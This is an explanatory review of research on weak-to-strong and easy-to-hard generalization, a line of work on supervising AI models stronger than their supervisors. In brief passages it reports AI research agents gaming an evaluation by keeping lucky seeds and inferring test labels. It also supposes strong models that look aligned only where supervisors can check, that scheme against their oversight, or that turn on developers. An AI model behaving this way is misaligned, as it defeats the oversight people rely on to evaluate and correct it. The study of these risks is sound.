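# Does weak-to-strong generalization extend beyond classification to generation, reasoning and agentic tasks?

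## The 2023 experiments and three views of how far they reach

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong AI model trained on a weaker model's answers outperforms the weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in 2023 and offered it as a way to study a problem that grows as AI systems improve. Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely by having people rate their outputs, then training the models to produce more of what people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. If a system more capable than the raters wrote a million lines of intricate code, they could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run or did what the user wanted, and the system would learn from their mistakes.

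OpenAI's original experiments dealt mostly with questions that have two possible answers. But people often ask AI to write out a solution, answer a question on which tastes differ, or take many actions in a row on a computer. Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization extends to such tasks, and their disagreement starts from the details of those experiments.

### A small model in the human's place

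Nobody can yet test how well humans supervise a broadly superhuman system, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human. They took a small pretrained language model, one trained only to predict text from a large corpus, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on half of a dataset, using ground truth, the answers known to be correct. This model, the weak supervisor, then labeled the other half of the data. They trained a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels, errors included. They also trained another copy of the larger model on ground truth. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do with accurate labels.

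All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in these experiments is a small member of that family, not GPT-2 itself.

To compare results across tasks, the team defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling 80. Then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, meaning the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, one that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, and one that scored below its supervisor would have a negative PGR. PGR doesn't show the size of the gap, since a rise from 60 to 61 under a ceiling of 62 also gives 0.5. It also doesn't show how well the larger model would have done without training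 from the supervisor, which mattered in chess.

### Questions with two answers

The language tasks came from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question, for example, became a set of question-and-answer pairs, and the model only had to mark each pair correct or incorrect. They balanced the two classes, so random guessing would score about 50%.

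In naive fine-tuning, the student trains on all the supervisor's labels with no filtering or correction. Students trained this way beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, and the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. On a separate task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the share recovered was only about 10%.

The students also picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 percentage points higher when Burns and colleagues stopped training at the point of best accuracy than when they trained to the end. Finding that point requires the correct answers, so this method is no use in practice. Larger students copied the errors less than smaller ones did, even though the training objective rewarded copying.

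To discourage copying further, the team added what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training drives down. The usual one here, cross-entropy (CE), grows as the student's predicted probabilities move away from the labels. The modified version is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to example x is "yes", f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the student trains towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so its prediction stays roughly the same. Naive fine-tuning would have pulled it down towards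 0.3.

This change raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helped little or slightly hurt when the two models were close in size. The research group EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with eight billion. The basic effect appeared on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of them, but this is weak evidence of an advantage (p = 0.135 on a t-test). The original results also showed little benefit at these sizes.

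The rounding step ties the method to classification. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch rounds up to "yes", which they can do because they know the classes are balanced. They describe this balancing as practical only when there are few classes. A written solution to a maths problem has no list of options to round to and no known share of correct answers, and two good solutions may have hardly a sentence in common. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) therefore judged in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* that the loss does not extend naturally to open-ended generation, and they built a different method. The OpenAI team had tried one variant that might adapt better, which trains the student towards the product of the two models' probabilities and needs no balancing across a batch. It beat naive fine-tuning in early tests on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence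 loss.

Researchers have since come close to recovering the whole gap on two-way classification, at least for small models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at the company Anthropic in which nine AI agents searched for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The best of four earlier methods, which two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning, reached 0.23. The agents' top method also worked on maths and coding data not used in the search. But when the team adapted another of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by keeping lucky random seeds or working out test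 labels from changes in the score. A PGR near 1 on one dataset therefore needs confirmation on others, even for yes-or-no questions.

### Chess, the one generative task

In the chess task, the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing between two. It received the list of moves leading to a position in a lichess.org puzzle and had to write the next move, which counted as correct only if it was the best one. The supervisor's labels were also whole moves, so a wrong label was a specific wrong move.

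The results varied much more than on the language tasks. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, rose with supervisor size, and passed 40% where supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, though, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks. If other generative tasks behave like chess, the method becomes less effective as the gap between supervisor and student widens, and supervising superhuman systems would involve the widest gaps.

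A comparison in the paper's appendix makes the chess results look worse. The pretraining data included chess games, so the larger models could already solve many puzzles zero-shot (with no further training). Some strong students with much weaker supervisors counted as cases of weak-to-strong generalization because they beat those supervisors, even though training had lowered their scores below the same model's zero-shot result.

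Small gaps between supervisor and student had gone well and large ones badly, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in small steps, which they call bootstrapping. The weak supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels 50,000 new puzzles for a larger one. The chain passes through two intermediate models before reaching the final student. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off under the direct method. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the chatbot preferences. The team's post hoc explanation is that a wider gap had not lowered PGR on those tasks in the first place.

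The chess results are still weak evidence about generation, because the output is a few characters long and has a single correct answer. The student never has to write out its reasoning or recover from an early mistake.

### Two ways the analogy could mislead

Burns and colleagues name two "disanalogies" that may make their set-up easier than the real problem and so inflate their results.

One is imitation saliency. Future models will have trained on vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. Given flawed human labels, such a model might learn to reproduce human answers, including the mistakes. The students of 2023 had no comparable training in predicting small language models, so copying them was harder. The team tested an extreme case in which copying was effortless, by adding a line to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's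 answer ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 under naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

A second experiment held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of error. The student scored well above its supervisor when the wrong labels were random, because it could not predict them, but gained almost nothing when they followed a pattern it could reproduce exactly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly reports larger gains on tasks where supervisor and student resemble each other less. Gains from human supervision therefore depend on how human errors will look to a superhuman model, and small language models are a poor guide to that.

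The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining text already included examples of people doing the tasks, such as answering simple science questions on forums. Drawing out an ability that humans demonstrate in the pretraining data may be much easier than drawing out knowledge that no human has ever displayed. The evidence here is more encouraging, because the team repeated the experiment with image models pretrained on pictures alone, without category labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier, acted as supervisor and scored 56.6%. The larger of two students reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not require pretraining data that shows the task being performed. However, this task was also classification, and recognising everyday objects is far from superhuman knowledge.

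### The case that the ability is already there

On the most optimistic view, weak-to-strong generalization should extend to generation, reasoning and agentic work because the supervisor does not have to teach the student anything. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether that code follows the user's instructions. Training then only has to elicit this knowledge, and rough labels may be enough to indicate which task is meant. The argument does not depend on how many answers a question has. Yang and colleagues apply it to mathematics, defining a strong model as one with abilities that have not been fully elicited. When naive fine-tuning fell short on reasoning problems, they attributed this to the training method and looked for a better one.

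Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, remove the supervisor altogether. Their algorithm searches for labels that obey simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to one sum cannot both be right, and that are mutually predictable, meaning that the pretrained model can infer each label from all the others. They then train the model on those labels. Its accuracy at judging maths solutions was 77.0%, against 78.1% for training on ground truth. In a small case of drawing out an ability that people lack, it was about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, while human annotators were 60% accurate.

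The same authors propose extending weak-to-strong generalization from classification to open-ended work by eliciting a good judge, then using reinforcement learning to train a second model to produce what the judge approves of. They trained a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 this way. On average it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The approach depends on how reliable the judge remains when another model is optimising against it, which the 2023 experiments did not test.

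There is also evidence that the ability comes from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment on hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two families of open language models. Students beat their supervisors only when they came from later snapshots, and the transition was fairly sharp. A mathematical model in the paper suggests why. Once the student's parameters are close enough to the correct concept, at a distance d, training pulls them towards it with a strength of at least μd², while the supervisor's bias pushes back with a strength of at most φd, where μ and φ are constants. The pull is guaranteed to be stronger while d is greater than φ/μ, so the student improves at first and then stalls at a distance that depends on how biased the supervisor is. A student that starts from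 random parameters never gets close enough to benefit, even with correct labels. The proof assumes that the concept is too hard to learn from scratch, which partly builds in the need for pretraining, so the snapshot results are better evidence.

This view has an acknowledged limit, which is that elicitation reaches only what is salient to the model, meaning prominent in what it has already learned. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, the model had no way to discover this private preference, and it did no better than chance. Correctness in arithmetic is salient in this sense, but whether a twenty-step plan serves its user's real interests may not be.

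### The case for reliable labels on easier problems

Other researchers propose changing which problems the supervisor labels. People can check easy problems accurately, so a developer can train the model on those alone and rely on it to apply the same skill to hard ones. Hase et al. and Sun et al. both developed this approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, in 2024. It is attractive because correct labels contain no errors for the model to copy, which removes the most direct cause of the imitation problem. It also suits generation, since a person can write a full, correct solution to an easy problem as readily as mark one right or wrong.

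The risk is instead that the hard problems differ from anything in training, and nobody can fully check the answers. Burns and colleagues, who ran some experiments of this kind, were unsure which set-up better represents the supervision of superhuman systems. Yang and colleagues object that the approach always needs high-quality answers, whereas weak-to-strong training does not.

In December 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan made a related proposal in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, written with help from Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger. He would train a system under strong human supervision in fields that are hard but easy to evaluate, and hope that it generalizes to neighbouring ones. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as AI safety research, but people have made more progress on it and can judge the results better. He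 expects this kind of generalization to be easier than generalizing from easy work to hard, though he says he may be wrong about cryptography.

The two approaches share researchers as well as ideas. In his lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase lists his own easy-to-hard paper under weak-to-strong generalization. He and Burns also both co-authored the work on unsupervised elicitation.

### The objection that the tests are too kind

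The sceptical view is that these results reveal little about superhuman systems, whatever the format of the task. It is best understood as an objection based on the two disanalogies. If students do well because they are bad at copying small models, and because they already saw the task in their pretraining text, then a high PGR reflects those favourable conditions. Adding generative tasks would not answer the objection, because a student that writes excellent solutions to school mathematics problems has also read many such solutions.

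Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, make a similar case against two related methods, easy-to-hard training and elicitation without labels. They argue that the usual test datasets are unrealistically convenient because truth is the most prominent feature in them, right and wrong examples come in equal numbers, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that lack these properties, and no method did reliably well on them. On a set of political statements, most methods detected a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether it was true. These experiments do not test training on a weak model's labels, but the 2023 language tasks also had balanced classes and definite answers, so the criticism plausibly applies to them too.

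*Super(ficial)-alignment* raises another worry, that a strong student may appear well aligned in areas its weak supervisor understands but misbehave in areas the supervisor does not. PGR would not show this outside an experiment, because computing it requires ground truth. Radhakrishnan suggests having one team train copies of the model to sabotage a supervision method while another team tries to show that the method still works. He thinks this test is probably too harsh for many weak-to-strong techniques. Even so, he finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that these techniques work on a scheming model, one that deliberately undermines its own oversight, though he does not regard this as fatal.

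Jan Leike, a member of the original team, shares some of this caution. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he calls using the method on tasks that nobody can evaluate a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan of taking it. He writes that a superhuman model would probably recognise when its developers took that leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. He would combine the method with scalable oversight, techniques that strengthen the human judge, for example by having AI assistants point out flaws in an answer. People with such help could supply the labels, and weak-to-strong training could use those labels to produce a stronger judge. Or developers could train a model by scalable oversight alone and use a weak-to-strong judge only to check the result, so that no one has to trust that judge without other support.

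## Can a strong model learn multi-step reasoning and agent tasks from a weak one?

A student can outscore its weak supervisor on maths problems or in a simulated shop for reasons largely unrelated to the supervision. The student may already have been able to do the task, or its training may have used correct answers indirectly, for example by keeping only solutions with the right result. Neither advantage would help people supervise a system whose work they cannot check. Interpreting each experiment therefore requires knowing how well the student did before training and what the researchers used to tell good work from bad.

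### Keeping the solutions on which two models agree

Yang and colleagues ran an early test on written reasoning in 2024. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Three small models served as supervisors and Llama2-70b as the student. The set-up followed the 2023 experiments, except that the supervisors' labels were whole written solutions.

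Naive fine-tuning did badly. With Gemma-2b as supervisor on MATH, the student scored 10.0%, below the supervisor's 11.6%, though the difference was only eight questions out of 500. The student beat its supervisor in the other five pairings of supervisor and dataset, but it never recovered as much as a quarter of the gap.

The team then tried a two-stage method. In the first stage, the student receives four of the supervisor's solutions as examples in its prompt, picked at random and possibly wrong, and writes its own solution to every training problem. The researchers keep only the problems on which both models reach the same final answer, because an answer is more likely to be right when two different models agree on it. With Gemma-2b as supervisor on GSM8K, 88% of the kept solutions had the correct answer, although Gemma-2b solved only 25% of the test problems. The filter was much less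 reliable on MATH, where 46% of the kept solutions were right with Llama2-7b as supervisor. The student then trains on the supervisor's kept solutions, its own kept solutions, or both.

The second stage uses the supervisor's mistakes. The student answers each problem ten times, and if at least six answers match, the researchers treat that answer as correct. They then pair a solution that reaches it with one that doesn't, and train the student to prefer the first. One solution in each pair always comes from the weak supervisor. In one pair, the supervisor had overlooked "twice" in a word problem and answered 15, while the student's solutions reached 25.

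On GSM8K, Gemma-2b scored 25.17% and its student reached 60.12% after the first stage, about three quarters of the way to the ceiling. Most of this was the student's own ability, since it already scored 56.48% with the four weak examples in its prompt and no training. The 60.12% also came from training on the student's own solutions. Training on Gemma-2b's filtered solutions gave 45.03%, worse than prompting. With four more carefully chosen examples, the prompted score rose to 64.06%, and training added just 0.69 points.

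The student did need the examples. Without them it scored 18.35%, even when the prompt asked it to think step by step. This fits the view that weak supervision elicits an existing ability, since a few unreliable solutions were enough to show the student what kind of answer to give. But the result is a poor argument for training on thousands of weak solutions, because a person could write four correct ones instead.

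The second stage provides better evidence of the supervisor's contribution. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, preference training raised the student's accuracy from 62.62% to 66.19%. When both solutions in every pair came from the student, accuracy instead fell slightly, from 62.62% to 62.40%. So the weak model's solutions added information that the student's own lacked. On MATH, though, the same form of preference training lowered accuracy with all three supervisors. A variant raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 questions.

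Yang and colleagues also tried a newer pair of models. Llama3-70b already did so well on GSM8K and MATH from examples in its prompt that further training helped little or did harm, so they moved to OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems from several disciplines. The weak model, Llama3-8b-instruct, scored 11.82%. The student, Llama3-70b, scored 12.46% with naive fine-tuning and 15.65% with the full method. It scored only 8.63% when prompted with weak examples, so its prompted ability does not explain this gain. However, the full method's 3.19-point lead over naive fine-tuning amounts to ten of the test's 313 questions, which could easily be chance.

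### Why strict filtering can backfire

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can surpass its supervisor. In pseudolabel correction, the student correctly labels examples that the supervisor got wrong. In coverage expansion, the student does well on examples the supervisor left unlabeled, perhaps because the supervisor was not confident.

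Both depend on bad examples having good neighbours. Let A be the correctly labeled examples and B the wrongly labeled or unlabeled ones. For any group U within B, let N(U) be its neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. The data satisfy what the authors call (c, q)-expansion if every group U that makes up more than a share q of B meets this condition:

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

With c at 0.5, a group that makes up 20% of the wrongly labeled examples must have neighbours that make up more than 10% of the correctly labeled ones. A student that treats neighbours alike can copy the supervisor's mistake on that group only by also getting many of those neighbours wrong, which training penalises. The proof applies to classifiers with a fixed set of labels and assumes the supervisor mislabels fewer than half of the examples it covers in each class. Gemma-2b solved about one MATH problem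 in nine, so the theory gives no guarantee on MATH.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to written maths. They sampled ten solutions per question from the weak model and kept a question only if enough of the solutions gave the same answer. They found that raising this threshold made the labels more accurate but removed hard questions. The average difficulty of the kept questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

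When Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on MATH, the student scored 34.4% if it was trained only on problems where at least seven of the supervisor's ten solutions matched. Requiring all ten to match lowered the student's score to 22.6%, below the supervisor's 23.8%. A filter that strict amounts to training on easy problems, with an imperfect supervisor's consistency as the measure of easiness.

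Shi and colleagues restore the hard questions by having the newly trained student answer the discarded ones. They add its most consistent answers to the training set and train the original large model again on the combined data. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B scored 75.20% with naive fine-tuning, 80.28% with filtering, and 81.50% with the restored questions added.

### How a small gap inflates the gap recovered

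Expressed as PGR, that improvement on GSM8K is a leap from 7% to 120%. The supervisor scored 74.80% and the ceiling was 80.36%, so the whole gap was 5.56 points:

- naive fine-tuning: (75.20 − 74.80) / 5.56 = 0.07
- full method: (81.50 − 74.80) / 5.56 = 1.20

Each point of accuracy changes PGR by 18 percentage points. The 81.50% is also the best result from 16 combinations of thresholds, and the worst, 79.37%, gives a PGR of 82%. PGR can also change with the size of the test, as when one student from the Deepseek family had a PGR of 119.5% on 500 MATH questions but 98.5% on 5,000. Yang and colleagues had already judged differences in PGR between their supervisors uninformative and relied on accuracy instead.

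A student can reach a PGR above 100% without exceeding its own abilities, because the ceiling is its score after training on one particular set of correct solutions, and it may learn more from others. For instance, Yang and colleagues found that their student usually learned more from its own solutions than from the supervisor's, even though both sets had the same final answers.

On MATH, Llama 3 70B improved from 27.2% to 35.2%. (The main text gives the first figure as 18.2%, but only 27.2% fits the reported PGR of 36%.) This is a substantial gain over naive fine-tuning, but Shi and colleagues do not report how well the large model performed before training. Prompting might have achieved much of the gain, since Yang and colleagues found that a few examples in the prompt brought out most of Llama 3 70B's ability on the same two datasets.

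### Long reasoning from a small supervisor

Many recent models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. They attempt problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, asked whether a large model could pick up the same skill more cheaply, by imitating a small model that had already gone through this training. Their measure, reasoning gap recovered (RGR), is PGR with a different ceiling:

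RGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (same student after reinforcement learning − weak supervisor)

"Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision" reports that weak supervision recovered 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the supervisor had 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, the supervisor scored 59.0% and the student reached 79.0%, compared with 80.2% when the same student was trained with reinforcement learning. But the weakly supervised student trained only on chains of thought that ended in the correct answer, and selecting those requires ground truth. Without the selection, it scored 71.2% and recovered 58% of the gains.

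The table gives the MATH results for this student, which scored 60.2% before training. The last column uses the student's starting score in the formula instead of the supervisor's score.

| Supervisor | Chains of thought used | Supervisor's score | Student after training | RGR | Recovered from student's own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | all | 32.2 | 52.0 | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5B | correct answers only | 32.2 | 69.2 | 77% | 45% |
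| 1.5B | all | 59.0 | 71.2 | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5B | correct answers only | 59.0 | 79.0 | 94% | 94% |
| 1.5B | wrong answers only | 59.0 | 70.2 | 53% | 50% |

Training on all of the smallest supervisor's outputs lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The result still counts as weak-to-strong generalization, with an RGR of 41%, because the supervisor scored only 32.2%. The same thing happened to some students in the 2023 chess experiments.

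The results with the 1.5B supervisor are more impressive. Student and supervisor began at almost the same level, and the student ended 11 points higher without any filtering. Chains of thought that led to wrong answers worked nearly as well as the full set, so the student seems to have learned to work through a problem at length rather than simply absorbing correct results. The results from a 32B supervisor without reinforcement learning support this, since its student scored 67.2%, lower than the 1.5B supervisor's student.

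The supervisors had still learned to reason from correct answers, through reinforcement learning on maths problems. People also learn to reason from problems with known answers, so one could argue that such a model is a fair stand-in for a human. The harder test is whether the skill carries over to subjects in which the supervisor never had this feedback.

Yuan and colleagues included one set of questions outside mathematics, the graduate-level science test GPQA, where the student's score rose from 14% to 32% without filtering. Random guessing on its four-option questions would score about 25%, so the untrained student was probably failing to give answers in a usable form. Some of the gain may come from fixing this.

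Several methods from 2026 try to pass on what the weak model learned from reinforcement learning without having the student copy its solutions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) objects that imitating a small model also imports the limits of its capacity. In its method the student writes its own solution y to a problem x and receives the reward

r(x, y) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

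where the two terms are the weak model's log-probabilities for that solution after and before reinforcement learning. A solution earns a positive reward if the training made the weak model more likely to write it, even if the weak model would still rarely do so. *Allspark* (2026) describes two related methods. One adds a contrast between weak models to the student's own predictions and trains the student towards the result. The other, from *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), uses the weak model's change to adjust a training signal that comes from an automatic checker, so it depends on checkable answers directly.

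*Trust Functions* (2026) also filters the weak model's answers, but uses the model's internal activations to predict which ones are correct. Students trained on the trusted answers matched and sometimes outperformed students trained on ground truth in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Training such a predictor presumably requires some answers that people know to be right or wrong. Its value for supervising superhuman systems would then depend on whether it stays accurate on problems nobody can check.

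### Agents that learn from a weaker agent's attempts

Very few experiments involve agents. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the only one from 2025 or 2026 that trains a strong agent on a weak agent's trajectories, the sequences of actions and observations from its attempts at a task. The experiment uses three simulated environments. In WebShop the agent searches for and buys a product that fits a request, in ScienceWorld it carries out elementary science experiments, and in AlfWorld it does household chores. Each environment scores a finished attempt from 0 to 1.

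In the main experiment, Llama2-7B supervised Llama2-13B. The weak model first learned from expert demonstrations, then attempted each training task several times, with different sampling settings to vary its attempts. The researchers kept both the failures and the successes.

They merged these attempts into a trajectory tree. Two attempts share a branch as long as they take the same actions after similar observations, and they split where the actions differ. For example, if two attempts to buy a concealer begin with the same search but then click on different products, only one of which is within the price limit, the tree splits at the click that led to their different outcomes.

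Ye and colleagues trained the student from the tree in two ways. One takes pairs of continuations that start from the same point but end with different scores, and trains the student to prefer the better one. The other uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, to look for the best path. The search repeatedly descends the tree, choosing at each point the step v with the highest value of

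UCB(v) = r(v)/c(v) + γ · √(log C / c(v))

Here r(v) is the total reward from earlier passes through that step, c(v) is the number of those passes, C is the overall visit count, and γ is a constant. The first term favours steps that have led to high rewards, and the second favours steps the search has rarely tried. Once the search ends, the student learns to imitate the path with the best average reward at each step.

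The table shows average reward, multiplied by 100.

| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, demonstrations and its own scored attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Student, preference pairs from the weak model's tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
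| Student, search of the weak model's tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The ceiling was the strong model trained first on demonstrations and then to prefer expert trajectories to its own. The student that learned from tree search came close to this ceiling in two environments and passed it in ScienceWorld. Search also helped when Qwen2.5-7B supervised Qwen2.5-14B, with a WebShop score of 76.1, compared with 71.7 using expert demonstrations.

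These gains are large, but the weak model does not judge any of the trajectories. It supplies the attempts, and the environment's reliable, automatic score is used to label each one, choose the better continuation in each pair, and guide the search. In the search version, the student never imitates a known failure, because failed attempts are used only to identify the best path. This is closer to reinforcement learning in which a weaker model does the exploration than to a person supervising an agent whose work they can't evaluate.

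The weak trajectories may still have value of their own. The strong model that practised on its own attempts also had access to the environment's scores, yet it did worse than either student. Better supervisors also led to better students. On WebShop, Llama3-8B scored 60.8 with expert demonstrations, 63.7 with search over Llama2-7B's attempts and 65.3 with search over Llama2-13B's. But the strong model's own attempts never went through the tree search, so the selection method could account for much of the difference. It is also unclear whether the students had themselves trained on expert demonstrations before learning from the tree.

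Ye and colleagues offer a proof that training on preference pairs from the tree can beat expert demonstrations. The proof assumes that fitting those pairs better brings the student closer to the best achievable performance, but this is much of what experiments need to show. They acknowledge that a misaligned weak model could pass on its misalignment, but did not test this. A more direct test of weak supervision would have the weak model label trajectories as successes or failures, and use the environment's score only to evaluate the trained student.

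## Is it better to supervise easy problems reliably?

Most of the large gains on reasoning and agent tasks came from experiments that used correct answers or automatic scores at some stage. In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers assume that training needs correct answers, and they use only answers to problems that people can judge.

Weak-to-strong training assumes that people's judgements of work on hard problems are still informative, and it can fail if the model learns to copy their errors. Easy-to-hard training assumes that people know which problems they can judge, and that hard problems require more of the same skill as easy ones. A subtler risk of easy-to-hard training is that being right and looking right to a grader get the same marks on easy problems, so the training data would not establish whether people want correct answers or convincing ones.

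### Training a judge on easy mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the approach on MATH, which grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and trained on full solutions to them. For levels 4 and 5, the models received only the questions. The models were versions of Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

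1. Train a generator, a model that writes solutions, on the easy problems.
2. Train an evaluator on solutions to the easy problems. The main type is a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each line of a solution is correct.
3. Apply the evaluator to new solutions, including solutions to hard problems, either to choose among them or to reward the generator in reinforcement learning.

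The team chose among solutions by weighted voting. The generator writes many solutions to a problem, and each counts toward its final answer with a weight equal to the product of the evaluator's scores for its lines. Suppose three solutions arrive at 12, with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and one arrives at 15 with a weight of 0.7. A simple majority would pick 12, but weighted voting picks 15 because 0.7 exceeds the other three weights' total of 0.4. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B model scored 52.5% on a 500-problem test, compared with at most 46.0% for simple majority voting over 256 solutions. With equal numbers of solutions, weighted voting still consistently scored higher, and by more on the hard levels.

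Sun and colleagues expected an evaluator to transfer better than a generator because checking is often easier than solving. Solving a hard problem may require an unusual idea, whereas checking the solution means deciding whether each step follows, and those steps may be no harder than the ones in easy problems. In one result that supports this, an evaluator trained only on whether final answers were right agreed more closely with the step-by-step evaluator than with the answer labels, so it had apparently learned to check steps. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that one type of reward model can score correct answers above wrong ones without becoming much more likely to write correct answers itself. The proof does not address transfer to harder problems.

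It is less clear that evaluators transfer better than generators. The 7B generator solved 12.2% of the hard problems after fine-tuning on easy problems alone, compared with 13.0% after training on hard problems and 9.9% after training on both. It therefore lost little by never seeing a hard solution. The voting results show that the evaluator is useful on hard problems, but they don't measure how much accuracy it loses there.

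The reinforcement learning results are weaker than the headline suggests. The best 7B model scored 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. But its score on the hard levels rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of three problems out of roughly 260. A preference-training method reached the same scores without using any hard questions. Adding hard questions whose only reward came from the evaluator lowered that method's score on the hard levels to 10.7%.

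A second dataset, in which people had labeled the individual steps, gave better results. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy in percent.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy questions, rewarding correct answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning on all questions, rewarding correct answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
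| Then reinforcement learning on all questions, with the evaluator scoring the hard ones | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |

Here the evaluator's rewards worked better on hard problems than correct answers did. The difference is only 11 problems, which could be due to chance, and the evaluator also had the advantage of scoring every step.

The evaluator was more clearly useful for choosing among computer programs. After training on introductory problems, it picked one of 16 programs that a 34B model wrote for each interview-level problem. This solved 10.7% of the problems, compared with 6.0% when using the model's single most likely program. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of the problems, so the evaluator often failed to pick a correct program when there was one.

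### How far a few easy examples go

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, worked without an evaluator and simply asked how well a model answers hard questions after seeing easy ones. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with every score taken on hard test questions:

SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

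If a model scores 40 untrained, 50 after training on easy examples and 52 after training on hard ones, SGR is 10/12, or 83%. SGR measures improvement over the model's own untrained score, so it doesn't count abilities the model already had as effects of training, whereas PGR can.

The team measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures: school grade, expert rating, type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how much trouble smaller language models had with a question. The measures agreed poorly with one another, but easy examples worked well on all six human measures. With eight or ten easy examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap.

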